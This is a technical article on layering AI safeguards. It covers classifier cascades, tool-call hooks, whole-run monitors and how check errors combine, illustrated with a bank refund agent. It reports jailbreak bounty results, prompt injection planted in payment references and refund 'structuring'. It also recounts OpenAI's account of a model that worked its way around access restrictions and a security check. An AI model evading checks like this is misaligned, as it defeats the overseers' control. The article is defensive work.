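Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to reduce the computation the exchange classifier needs. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first step that took little computation discarded most of the irrelevant material.

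Both stages of the new system read the request and the answer together. The first stage was a model about a third the size of the second, which was a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. GuardChain, the jailbreak cascade described earlier, could block a request at any stage, but the first stage of this system could only let an exchange continue or pass it to the second. A false alarm at the first stage used some computation but didn't lead to a refusal. The researchers could therefore set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data, which also sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage.

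If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs:

```
1/3 + 0.10 * 1 = 0.43 units
```

The first stage accounts for 77% of this because it processes everything. Making the second stage more efficient would save little, so the next improvement had to come from the first.

The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The new Haiku 4.5 classifier and more efficient software would have cut computation by a factor of 3 even if that classifier had read all traffic, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

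Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A skilled and patient attacker may therefore succeed even when the rate in a reward program is low.

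### Why the stages should make different errors

*Agentic Security*, a 2026 review of language model tools for testing computer systems against attack, gives a useful calculation of what a second stage adds. In *Agentic Security* (2026), 5% of the cases are real. The first stage catches 90% of the real cases and flags 30% of the others. The second catches 85% of the real cases it receives and flags 10% of the others. If the two stages make independent errors, the odds that a case flagged by both is real are:

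```
odds = (0.05 / 0.95) * (0.90 / 0.30) * (0.85 / 0.10)
     = 0.053 * 3 * 8.5
     = 1.34
```

These odds correspond to a probability of 57%, compared with 14% after the first stage alone. But the cascade catches only 76.5% of the real cases, because each stage misses some.

If the second stage repeats all the first stage's errors, the last factor falls to 1 and the probability stays at 14%. This can easily happen when a developer uses the same model for both stages and changes only the prompt. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs in an important way, such as a model from another provider or one that reads a different kind of evidence.

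Cunningham and colleagues found a different kind of evidence in the guarded model's internal states. They compared how an activation probe and two text classifiers, all trained on similar data, ranked the same attempted jailbreaks. The probe and a text classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers.

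### The production system

The final version uses the probe as its first stage. It monitors every exchange while the model writes, at almost no extra cost, and passes suspicious ones to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The software doesn't discard the probe's score at that point but averages it with the classifier's:

```
z_final = 0.55 * z_probe + 0.45 * z_classifier
```

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −4. The combined score is −0.7, or 33%. If the classifier gave −1 instead, the combined score would be 0.65, or 66%. The classifier can therefore outweigh a high probe score, but only if its own score is strongly negative.

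Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, recording the system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At the same rates, the second stage would read about 550 of the bank's 10,000 daily messages, and the system would refuse five.

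| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.88 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.88 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the production system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the first cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The original 2025 system added 23.7%.

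How much refusals fell depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic reports that the production system refuses 0.05% of queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Its refusal rate is only about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the new paper, and slightly higher than those of the other two systems that read whole exchanges. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all refused queries, including any harmful ones.

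Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack succeeded on all eight questions. One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, higher than the rate measured for the separate classifiers.

Combining the campaigns gives somewhat stronger evidence. The three systems that read whole exchanges had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. By the same test as before, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4.5% of the time. But the later systems also used newer classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns. Participants in the later campaigns also received sample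 questions and grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. The combined result favors the newer systems as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from reading requests and responses together.

If the bank rents its model, it can't use a probe, but it could still build a cascade of two text classifiers at its gateway, using models from different providers.

### Deployments and outside tests in 2026

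Anthropic has continued to use real-time classifiers on its more capable models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had changed the classifiers repeatedly to make them cheaper and more robust, and that it generally runs a dedicated reward program before deploying a significant change. It knew of no universal jailbreak made public since May 2025, but paid participants and outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix these than it had hoped.

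According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company still applies real-time classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, reports that Opus 5 also has a two-stage system against cyber misuse, in which a probe reads all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model classifier.

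The cyber policy for Opus 5 shows why such a classifier may need both the request and the response. The policy allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to target. The response could describe a flaw in much the same way in either case, but the request would show which kind of program the user supplied.

These protections cover only the traffic that passes through them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations with its models had run without the blocking classifiers for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

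Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also tested several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the method needs is whether the system blocked each input. AISI notes that more than 3,700 hours of earlier human attacks on the classifiers had produced one complete success. The 3,700-hour figure differs from the production system's 1,736 hours, so the automated attack may have defeated an earlier version.

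Each blocked input that an attacker learns from also raises a flag. An operator that counts flags for each account, as the bank could with its request check, may therefore notice the attacker's search before it succeeds, unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts.

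## Checks around tool calls in an agent run

The checks described so far deal with one request and one answer. In an agent run, software calls the model repeatedly until the task ends, running tools between calls. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent harness" for this software, which also gives the model tools and memory and limits what it may do.

### A refund in five calls

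When a customer complains that the bank charged him twice, the model needs the payment records to answer, so it first outputs a request to look them up. The software runs the lookup and calls the model again with the result. The model then requests a £40 refund, the software pays it, and the model writes the reply in a third call.

This run has three model calls and two tool calls. With a hook before and after each call, the bank has ten places to run a check.

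| Call | A check before it can read | A check after it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | The complaint and the bank's instructions | The requested lookup |
| Tool call 1: look up payments | The account number for the lookup | The payment records |
| Model call 2 | The complaint and the payment records | The requested refund |
| Tool call 2: pay the refund | The amount and the receiving account | The payment system's confirmation or error |
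| Model call 3 | Everything so far, including the confirmation | The reply to the customer |

There are two more hooks, one at the start of the run, when the message arrives, and one at the end, when the reply leaves. A bank that used only these two could check the customer's complaint and the reply "I've refunded £40", but the second check would happen after the refund had been made.

Some neighboring hooks receive almost the same data. For example, the refund request reaches both the hook after model call 2 and the hook before tool call 2. But a model can request several tool calls in one output, and a check after the model call can detect that two of them refund the same payment. A check before the tool call usually receives one request at a time, though it runs no matter which model or agent requested the refund.

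A gateway for model calls covers only the six hooks around the model. If the application runs the tools itself, the bank has to attach the other four hooks in the application or send tool calls through a separate gateway.

### Hook points in the Agent Lifecycle Toolkit

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library from IBM with components for six points in a run: after the user's request, before and after the model call, before and after the tool call, and before the final response. Developers can add the components to an agent's code. They can also add some of them to a gateway that intercepts tool calls, which helps if they can't change the agent.

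SPARC, the toolkit's main check before a tool runs, works in three ways:

- Fixed rules catch tools that don't exist, missing parameters and values of the wrong type.
- One or more language models judge whether the tool suits the task, whether the values come from the conversation, and whether the agent has met any prerequisites.
- A conversion step corrects formats and units, such as dates and currencies.

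If SPARC rejects a call, the software skips it and sends the model the reason and a suggested correction. At the bank, SPARC could detect that the model requested a £400 refund when the recorded payment was £40, and the model could then correct the amount before any money moved.

SPARC's measured benefit is small. On simulated airline customer service tasks, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 26% to 30%. These tests measure accidental mistakes, not attacks. The toolkit also includes ToolGuard, which enforces business rules in code and would be more relevant to fraudulent refunds, but the paper doesn't report tests of it.

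### Before the tool runs

A check before the tool receives the exact action and can still prevent it, provided that the tool waits for the verdict.

The check has to read the arguments as well as the tool's name. *ToolFence* (2026) describes "within-tool hijacking", in which an attacker chooses an argument for a tool that the agent is allowed to use. A list of permitted tools can't protect the bank from this, because the refund tool is on the list and the attacker chooses the account number that the model passes to it.

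In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a hook at this point can allow the call, deny it, ask for permission, defer it or rewrite its arguments. Deferring ends the turn so the application can resume the call later. OpenAI's toolkit can also pause a run until a person approves an action. It saves the state of the run and continues from there after the decision. If an employee approves a refund the next morning, the bank should recheck the payment before sending the money, because a colleague may have refunded it in the meantime.

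#### Passports and policy packs

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a check that uses no language model. It relies on two documents. A passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each. A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. In simplified form, the check works like this:

```
def authorize(call, passport, policies):
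    if passport.status != "active":                   return DENY
    if call.capability not in passport.capabilities:  return DENY
    policy = policies.get(call.capability)
    if policy is None:                                return DENY
    if passport.assurance < policy.min_assurance:     return DENY
    for rule in policy.rules:
        if rule.matches(call.params, passport.limits): return DENY
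    if passport.limits.approval_required:             return ESCALATE
    return ALLOW
```

"Assurance" is how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, from a self-declared name to bank statements. `ESCALATE` means a person must decide, though the published software doesn't implement this yet. Each decision produces a signed log entry.

The same inputs always give the same decision, so a customer can't get an exception by arguing. But the rules are very simple. The sample policy pack for refunds denies a request if the amount exceeds the limit, the currency isn't supported or the reason code isn't on a list. The model supplies the reason code, so if a customer has misled the model, the code is probably wrong too.

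None of these rules establishes that the bank owes the refund. They can't look anything up, because Uchibeke excludes external data from them to keep decisions fast and predictable. The bank would have to add a check of its own:

```
def refund_is_owed(call, customer):
    payment = ledger.get(call.payment_id)
    return (payment.owner == customer.id
            and call.to_account == payment.from_account
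            and call.amount <= payment.amount
            and ledger.has_duplicate(payment)
            and not ledger.already_refunded(payment))
```

The value of `customer` has to come from the login session. If the model supplied it, an attacker could get the model to name someone else.

#### What the public test measured

Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the passport system with a public game in which people tried to persuade a banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. The paper compares the lowest of the game's five levels, which allows almost any transfer, with the highest, which permits the agent no actions and sets a limit of $0.

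| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy check | 586 | 1,911 |
| Calls denied | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

(Seven successes under the permissive policy date from a trial period before the check was fully in place, which is why there are more successes than allowed calls.)

The 74.6% shows how poorly the model protected the money by itself, since it declined to request a transfer in only 202 of the 788 attempts. The 0% is much less informative, because a policy that permits no transfers blocks every fraudulent one automatically. It does suggest that participants found no way around the hook. The three middle levels would be more relevant to a bank that has to pay some refunds, but the comparison omits them. It also doesn't measure how many legitimate transfers a useful policy would block.

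The check is fast, with a median time of 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds when run locally. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system, so an independent test would be useful.

### After the tool runs

A check that runs after a tool call can't undo a payment, but it can read the tool's result before the model does. The result may include text from outsiders. For example, anyone who sends the customer money can write text in the payment reference, and the lookup copies it into the model's context. A request check at the start of the run can't catch an instruction planted in that text, because the software hasn't fetched the records yet.

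Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared a check before each tool call with a check after it. Both checks used a language model. The first edited the call's arguments to remove private data that the tool didn't need, and the second edited the result to remove suspicious instructions. The table gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

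| Checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Before the tool | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| After the tool | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

Using both checks stopped no more attacks than using only the check after the tool, and the agent completed fewer tasks because the check before the tool sometimes removed information the task required.

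The bank still has reason to keep its check before the refund. In the experiment, the check before the tool could only delete data from a call, not refuse it, so it mainly helped against attempts to steal information. A check like `refund_is_owed` could have refused a payment to the wrong account. The experiment also assumes an honest user and a malicious tool result. If the customer is lying about a double charge, the payment records may contain nothing suspicious to remove.

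Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't treat the 0% as proof of security either, because they think the attacks in these benchmarks are too weak. They propose stronger attacks that adapt to the defense. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks succeeded when the check ran after the tool, compared with 68.8% without the check. They attribute the remaining successes largely to the benchmark counting any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does nothing harmful.

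A tool's result can also mislead the model even when no attacker is involved. A payment system might return a success code with the message "Service under maintenance", and the assistant might then tell the customer that his refund is on its way. Wright and colleagues' Silent Error Review compares the result with the user's request and labels the task as accomplished, partly accomplished or not accomplished. On a benchmark of database queries, it nearly doubled one measure of how many queries the agent fully or partly completed.

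Another component of the toolkit shortens long results by having the model write a small program that extracts the required fields. Only the program's output goes into the context. Across 15 models, this improved performance by 16% on average over having the model read the data directly. It could also help with privacy at the bank, because if the program extracts only the two payments, an old address elsewhere in the record never reaches the context.

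### Coverage when agents hand over work

Developers often divide a task among several agents, and what each check covers then depends on what they attached it to. Suppose the bank uses OpenAI's Agents SDK, with one agent to sort incoming messages, a second to look up payments and issue refunds, and a third to write the reply. The SDK runs input checks only for the first agent, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that output checks run only for the last.

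| Agent | Its input checks | Its output checks | Checks on its function tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the message | Run | Don't run | Run, if it has any |
| Looks up payments and issues refunds | Don't run | Don't run | Run |
| Writes the reply | Don't run | Run | Run, if it has any |

The agent that handles the refund is in the middle of the run, so no input or output check the bank attached to it would protect the refund. A check attached to the refund tool runs on every call to that tool. It can let the call proceed, skip it and send the model an explanation, or stop the run with an error.

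Tool checks work only on function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the toolkit's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. They also don't cover the handoff from one agent to the next, and OpenAI offers no direct setting for attaching them to an agent that another agent uses as a tool. If the refund agent could also run shell commands, it might be able to reach the payment system without triggering the refund tool's check. The bank should therefore enforce the same limits in the payment system itself.

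The pause for human approval has wider coverage. According to OpenAI, it also works when the tool belongs to an agent later in the chain or to a nested agent, so the bank can require approval for large refunds regardless of which agent requests them.

The type of check can also determine where it runs. In OpenAI's separate library of ready-made checks, the detector for planted instructions runs before and after each tool call, but the checks for personal data and jailbreaks run only on the agent's input and output. An agent with a tool for sending emails could therefore email a customer's address to someone else without the personal data check running on the message. By default, the library blocks a tool call that fails its check and lets the agent continue, so it can explain the problem to the user. Developers can stop the whole run instead.

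In Claude Code, hooks from settings files, company policies and plugins also run when a subagent (a helper agent) uses a tool, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. These hooks receive the ID of the subagent that made the call. A hook defined for one subagent runs only while that subagent is active.

This wider coverage still depends on a matcher, a filter that selects tools by name. A hook with the matcher `issue_refund` runs only for the tool with exactly that name. If a developer later adds `issue_credit`, which also pays money to customers, the hook won't run for it, and calls to it will go through the normal permission rules. The bank could match all tools and select which calls to examine within the check itself, or test the matcher whenever someone adds a tool.

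### Acceptable actions that add up to harm

Suppose the assistant may refund up to £50 without approval, and a customer gets ten refunds of £45 for different small complaints. Each refund is within the limit, but the total is £450. Uchibeke calls this a "structuring" attack and acknowledges that the current version of the passport system checks each call separately. The sample passport contains a daily cap of $25,000, but the sample refund rules check only the $5,000 limit per transaction, so six refunds of $5,000 in one day would pass the rules and exceed the cap. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

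The bank can keep such a total in its own check:

```
def within_total(call, customer, limit=100):
    with lock(customer.id):
        used = paid_last_30_days(customer.id) + reserved(customer.id)
        if used + call.amount > limit:
            return ESCALATE
        reserve(customer.id, call.amount)
    return ALLOW
```

The lock matters because an agent can start several tool calls at once. If the customer has already received £60 and the agent requests two £30 refunds in parallel, each check could read a total of £60 and approve its own call, bringing the total to £120. With the lock and the reservation, the second check also counts the first refund. If a payment fails, the software must cancel its reservation.

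A running total works only for harm that the bank can express as a sum. Other harmful sequences combine different actions. Changing a customer's address is routine, and so is sending a replacement card. If an impostor requests both in one conversation, the card goes to him. The bank could require approval for any card requested soon after a change of address, but to catch all such sequences with rules, it would need to think of every dangerous combination in advance.

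### Monitoring the whole run

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) argues that an agent's safety can depend on how requests, tool results and actions relate to each other. A monitor that reads the whole run can compare them without a separate rule for each combination.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company introduced such a monitor. OpenAI had given a limited number of employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

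In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a test only to the company's internal chat. The test's public instructions asked participants to post on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, after spending about an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have blocked outside access. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security check blocked its first attempt, but the model got past the check in a series of steps. OpenAI uses this case to show that each step can look acceptable by itself even when nobody would have approved the outcome. The model wrote its purpose in its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a monitor that read these could have noticed what it was doing.

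OpenAI paused access to the model and developed new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had become worse at this during long runs. The new monitor checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

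To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards reportedly caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low-severity. The size of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI gives no numbers and the model didn't necessarily misbehave the same way in each replay.

The severity rating is also somewhat lenient. One missed action was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on a machine, and it had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI reported on July 20, 2026, that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access several weeks earlier.

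#### Stopping at the right moment

A monitor of whole runs also has to decide when to intervene. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,139 simulated runs that each lead to harm. It marks two steps in each run: the first where a warning sign is visible, and the one at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor should stop the run at or after the first marked step but before the second. In the bank's example, the change of address might be the warning sign and the order for a new card the harmful step.

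GPT-4o, the best of 16 language models, stopped the run at the right time and identified the specific type of risk in 40.7% of cases. The average across the models was 28.2%. The most common timing error was stopping before any warning sign appeared, which happened in 46.6% of runs on average. Many smaller models reacted to alarming words rather than to the situation itself, and their performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones.

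A monitor that stopped at the right moment but named the wrong type of risk got no credit, so GPT-4o's 40.7% score understates how often its timing was right. GPT-4o also produced the initial labels for the benchmark, which may have favored it, although human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the final labels. Because all the runs lead to harm, the benchmark doesn't directly measure how often a monitor would interrupt a harmless run.

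Even so, the high share of early stops is a reason for the bank not to let a monitor end conversations by itself. The monitor could instead just mark a run as suspicious, and the software would then require approval for the next refund, change of address or new card. That way, a customer whose run is flagged by mistake can still ask about his fees.

Some other tests cover only finished runs. *ATBench* (2026) asks models to label them safe or unsafe, and *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a guard model that does this. These labels can help the bank find a problem or review an account, but they come too late to stop a payment. In *AgentDoG*'s evaluation, the full runs were also too long for the guard model ShieldGemma, which can read only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers split them into turns and labeled a run unsafe if any turn was. Splitting the ten £45 refunds this way would hide the problem again,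 because each turn would contain a single refund that looks acceptable on its own.

As with streamed answers, rereading the text at every check takes a lot of compute. If a run has 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the whole history after every step processes about 10 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for a single reading. The bank could reduce this by running the monitor only before actions that are hard to reverse. If the run had five such actions, the monitor would process at most 500,000 tokens.

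## Measuring what each check adds and what happens when one breaks

A check's miss rate doesn't measure how much the check adds to a system that already has others. If a new response check catches only answers to requests that the bank already blocks, it adds expense without preventing anything more. The miss rate also applies only when the check runs, but a checking service can time out or crash, and some messages never reach it.

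### Testing each check alone and together

The bank can measure a check's contribution by running the same traffic with no check, with each check alone, and with both. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the bank should generate each answer once, save it, and give the saved exchange to every check:

```
for request, answer, harmful in saved_exchanges:
    a = request_check(request)       # True if flagged
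    b = response_check(answer)
    counts[harmful, a, b] += 1
```

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 harmful answers. The request check misses 20% of them and the response check misses 25%, with these invented results:

| | Response check flags | Response check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request check flags | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Request check passes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

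The response check stops 750 harmful answers if it is the bank's only check, but adding it to the request check stops only 100 more than the request check stops alone. The figure of 100 is the relevant one for a bank deciding whether to drop the response check.

The label `harmful` has to describe the response rather than the prompt, because Mishra and colleagues found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe.

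The bank can't use saved answers for a check that edits the request, such as a mask for card numbers, because the model would have received different text. The bank has to generate new answers instead.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) measures what share of the jailbreaks missed by each system's request check its response check caught. The test included only jailbreaks that had produced unsafe answers. AutoDefense, which has no request check, detected 47.3% of the unsafe answers. That rate isn't comparable with the response-check rates of the two-stage systems, because their response checks receive only the cases their request checks missed. The share of attacks that each whole system stops is a fairer comparison.

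The added contribution also has to justify the delay. GuardrailAgent's request check takes 6.8 seconds on average, and its response check takes another 3.6.

Results for single checks depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested parts of a defense for multi-agent systems on Agent Security Bench. Attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time when only the local checks on inputs, tool calls and tool results ran, compared with 36.6% when only a check of the whole system against task and role policies ran. For attacks that falsely claim a task is complete, the rates were 17.0% and 63.2%. The local checks help most when an attack enters through text they check, so a test built around harmful combinations of ordinary actions might favor the whole-system check.

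### The 2025 component test

Sharma and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Anthropic's 2025 system. They took a random 10% of the queries from their reward program and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of one from a model without safety training.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
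| Safety training and request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The response classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the request classifier. The researchers added it last and report no figure for it alone, so this result doesn't show that it is less useful than the request classifier.

If each attack gets the same answer in every configuration, the published numbers put that missing figure, the share of attacks that would succeed against the response classifier alone, between 0.5% and 12.5%. It would be 0.5% if the response classifier also stops every attack the request classifier stops, in which case the request classifier would add nothing, and 12.5% if it stops none of those attacks.

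The prompts also came from people attacking the complete system who knew its design. Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only 16% of them, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. People attacking a system with only one classifier would have written different prompts.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any commercial assistant. Refusing 44% of the attacks at random would have lowered the success rate from 14% to about 8%, so the classifiers did much better than chance. An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and let even fewer of the same attacks succeed, but nobody had written those attacks to defeat the improved version.

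For a later system against chemical weapons, the researchers chose the two classifiers' thresholds together, looking for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false positives under fixed limits. This makes sense for deployment, but it complicates testing each check separately. If the bank removes one of two checks tuned this way, the other's threshold still allows for false positives from the removed check. The bank should retune each check to use the full false-positive allowance on its own before comparing them.

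### Unfamiliar attacks and late flags

In the same paper, response classifiers did better on 5,681 held-out jailbreaks, which is surprising because classifiers usually do worse on unfamiliar data. Sharma and colleagues propose two explanations:

- They had held out ways of transforming the request. A new disguise for a question doesn't necessarily lead to a new kind of answer, so the test may not have been unfamiliar to the response classifier at all.
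- The held-out jailbreaks were more likely to make the model less capable, and its poorer answers may have looked more suspicious.

Neither explanation means that response checks handle new attacks better in general. To test its own response check, the bank needs both unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers, such as an address spelled out in words.

A test of a streaming check should also count the text that users receive before the flag. The chemical weapons system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreaks. The researchers then cut off each answer that only the response classifier had blocked at the token where the classifier triggered. A language model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. The simulation assumes that the software stops at that token, but the 128-token error in the earlier prototype shows that it may not.

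### How miss rates combine

When either check can block, a harmful answer gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the combined miss rate for two checks that read the same input, with miss rates p1 and p2 and a correlation ρ between their misses:

```
both miss = p1 * p2 + ρ * sqrt(p1 * (1 - p1) * p2 * (1 - p2))
```

With miss rates of 20% and 25%, the result depends almost entirely on ρ:

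| Relation between the misses | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5% |
| Partial overlap, as in the invented test above | 0.29 | 10% |
| Full overlap | 0.87 | 20% |

With full overlap, the check that misses 25% also misses everything the other misses, so it adds nothing. The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the two miss rates differ.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap between checks on 560 agent actions that a check should block. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges.

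| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns were less accurate than either language model, but they added more because they failed on different cases. A bank that already uses a language model as a guard may therefore gain more from a set of rules than from a second model.

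Other results also showed that a check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. An extra pack of patterns for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to any combination of three judges, because the judges already caught all the extra cases it found. A crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of cases still caught a few that three judges had missed.

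The near-independence might not hold against an attacker. Nobody in Yang's test was trying to evade the checks, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of a separate set of actions outside the rules' main area.

A judge could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Yang found that counting these referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five conclusions. The table above counts them as catches, but the miss rates for the cloud patterns count them as misses. The bank should count a referral as a catch only if an employee reviews it before the refund goes out.

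Adding more checks doesn't necessarily add protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. Without them, 74% of attacks succeeded. A guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and a method that compares the model's answers across altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference. One of these, an activation probe, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attack prompts.

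Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. A different method got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

### False positives and rare harm

False positives accumulate when any check can block a message. If one check flags 1% of harmless messages and another flags 2%, together they flag between 2% and 3%, depending on how many messages both flag.

Testing each check separately can greatly underestimate how many harmless prompts a long chain will refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before the next one checks it. Refusal rates also depend on the test prompts. The researchers had set several of the safeguards to block only 1% of a separate collection of general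 instructions.

The data a check receives also affects how often it raises false alarms. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak defenses, found that the same detection model flagged markedly fewer harmless prompts when it read both the request and the response than when it read only the request.

Most flags are already mistaken when harm is rare, and a second check can make this worse. Suppose the bank handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and each check has a false positive rate of 0.1%:

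| Checks | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that misses nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One check that misses 20% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Two checks that together miss 5% | 95 | About 2,000 | 5% |

The last row is calculated as if the checks' errors were independent. Compared with the row above it, the additional check catches 15 more harmful cases and flags about 1,000 more harmless ones, or 67 for each extra harmful case caught. That could be acceptable if an employee reviews each flagged refund, but not if the customer gets no answer.

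A check that misses nothing would need a false positive rate of 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the bank would have to run about 30,000 harmless requests through the check without a single false alarm. It can get these requests from ordinary traffic in a shadow deployment, as Anthropic did for its production system.

Ordinary traffic is much less useful for measuring misses. An employee who read 10,000 random requests would find one harmful case on average. The bank therefore needs a separate set of test attacks to measure the miss rate, and should expand that set with every real miss that a customer reports.

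### When a check doesn't answer

If a check crashes or times out, it returns no verdict, and the software must either let the traffic through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* documents a connection to Cygnal, a checking service that returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a text is to violate a policy. By default, LiteLLM waits up to 30 seconds for a reply and then fails open, meaning it lets the request proceed. It does the same when a reply has no usable score, for example because the score is missing, written as text or above 1. In both cases, the log records the status `guardrail_failed_to_respond`.

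If the developer sets `fail_open` to false, the request fails with an error instead. If the customer is already receiving a streamed answer, the stream ends with an error event.

The recommended setup runs Cygnal both before the call and after the response. If Cygnal stopped replying and each check had a 30-second timeout and failed open, a customer could wait up to a minute longer for an unchecked answer.

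If the bank uses one service at both points, one outage also disables both checks. If that service is down 1% of the time, the bank has neither check 1% of the time. With two such services that fail independently, it would have neither check only 0.01% of the time.

The cheaper error depends on the action. At 10,000 messages a day, an hour's outage affects about 417 messages, and at the earlier rate of 20 harmful messages a day, fewer than one of them is likely to be harmful. For questions about fees, failing open is reasonable. But if the card mask fails open, every card number in that hour goes to the model provider, and if the refund check fails open, the bank may pay money it can't get back. The bank can set the policy for each check:

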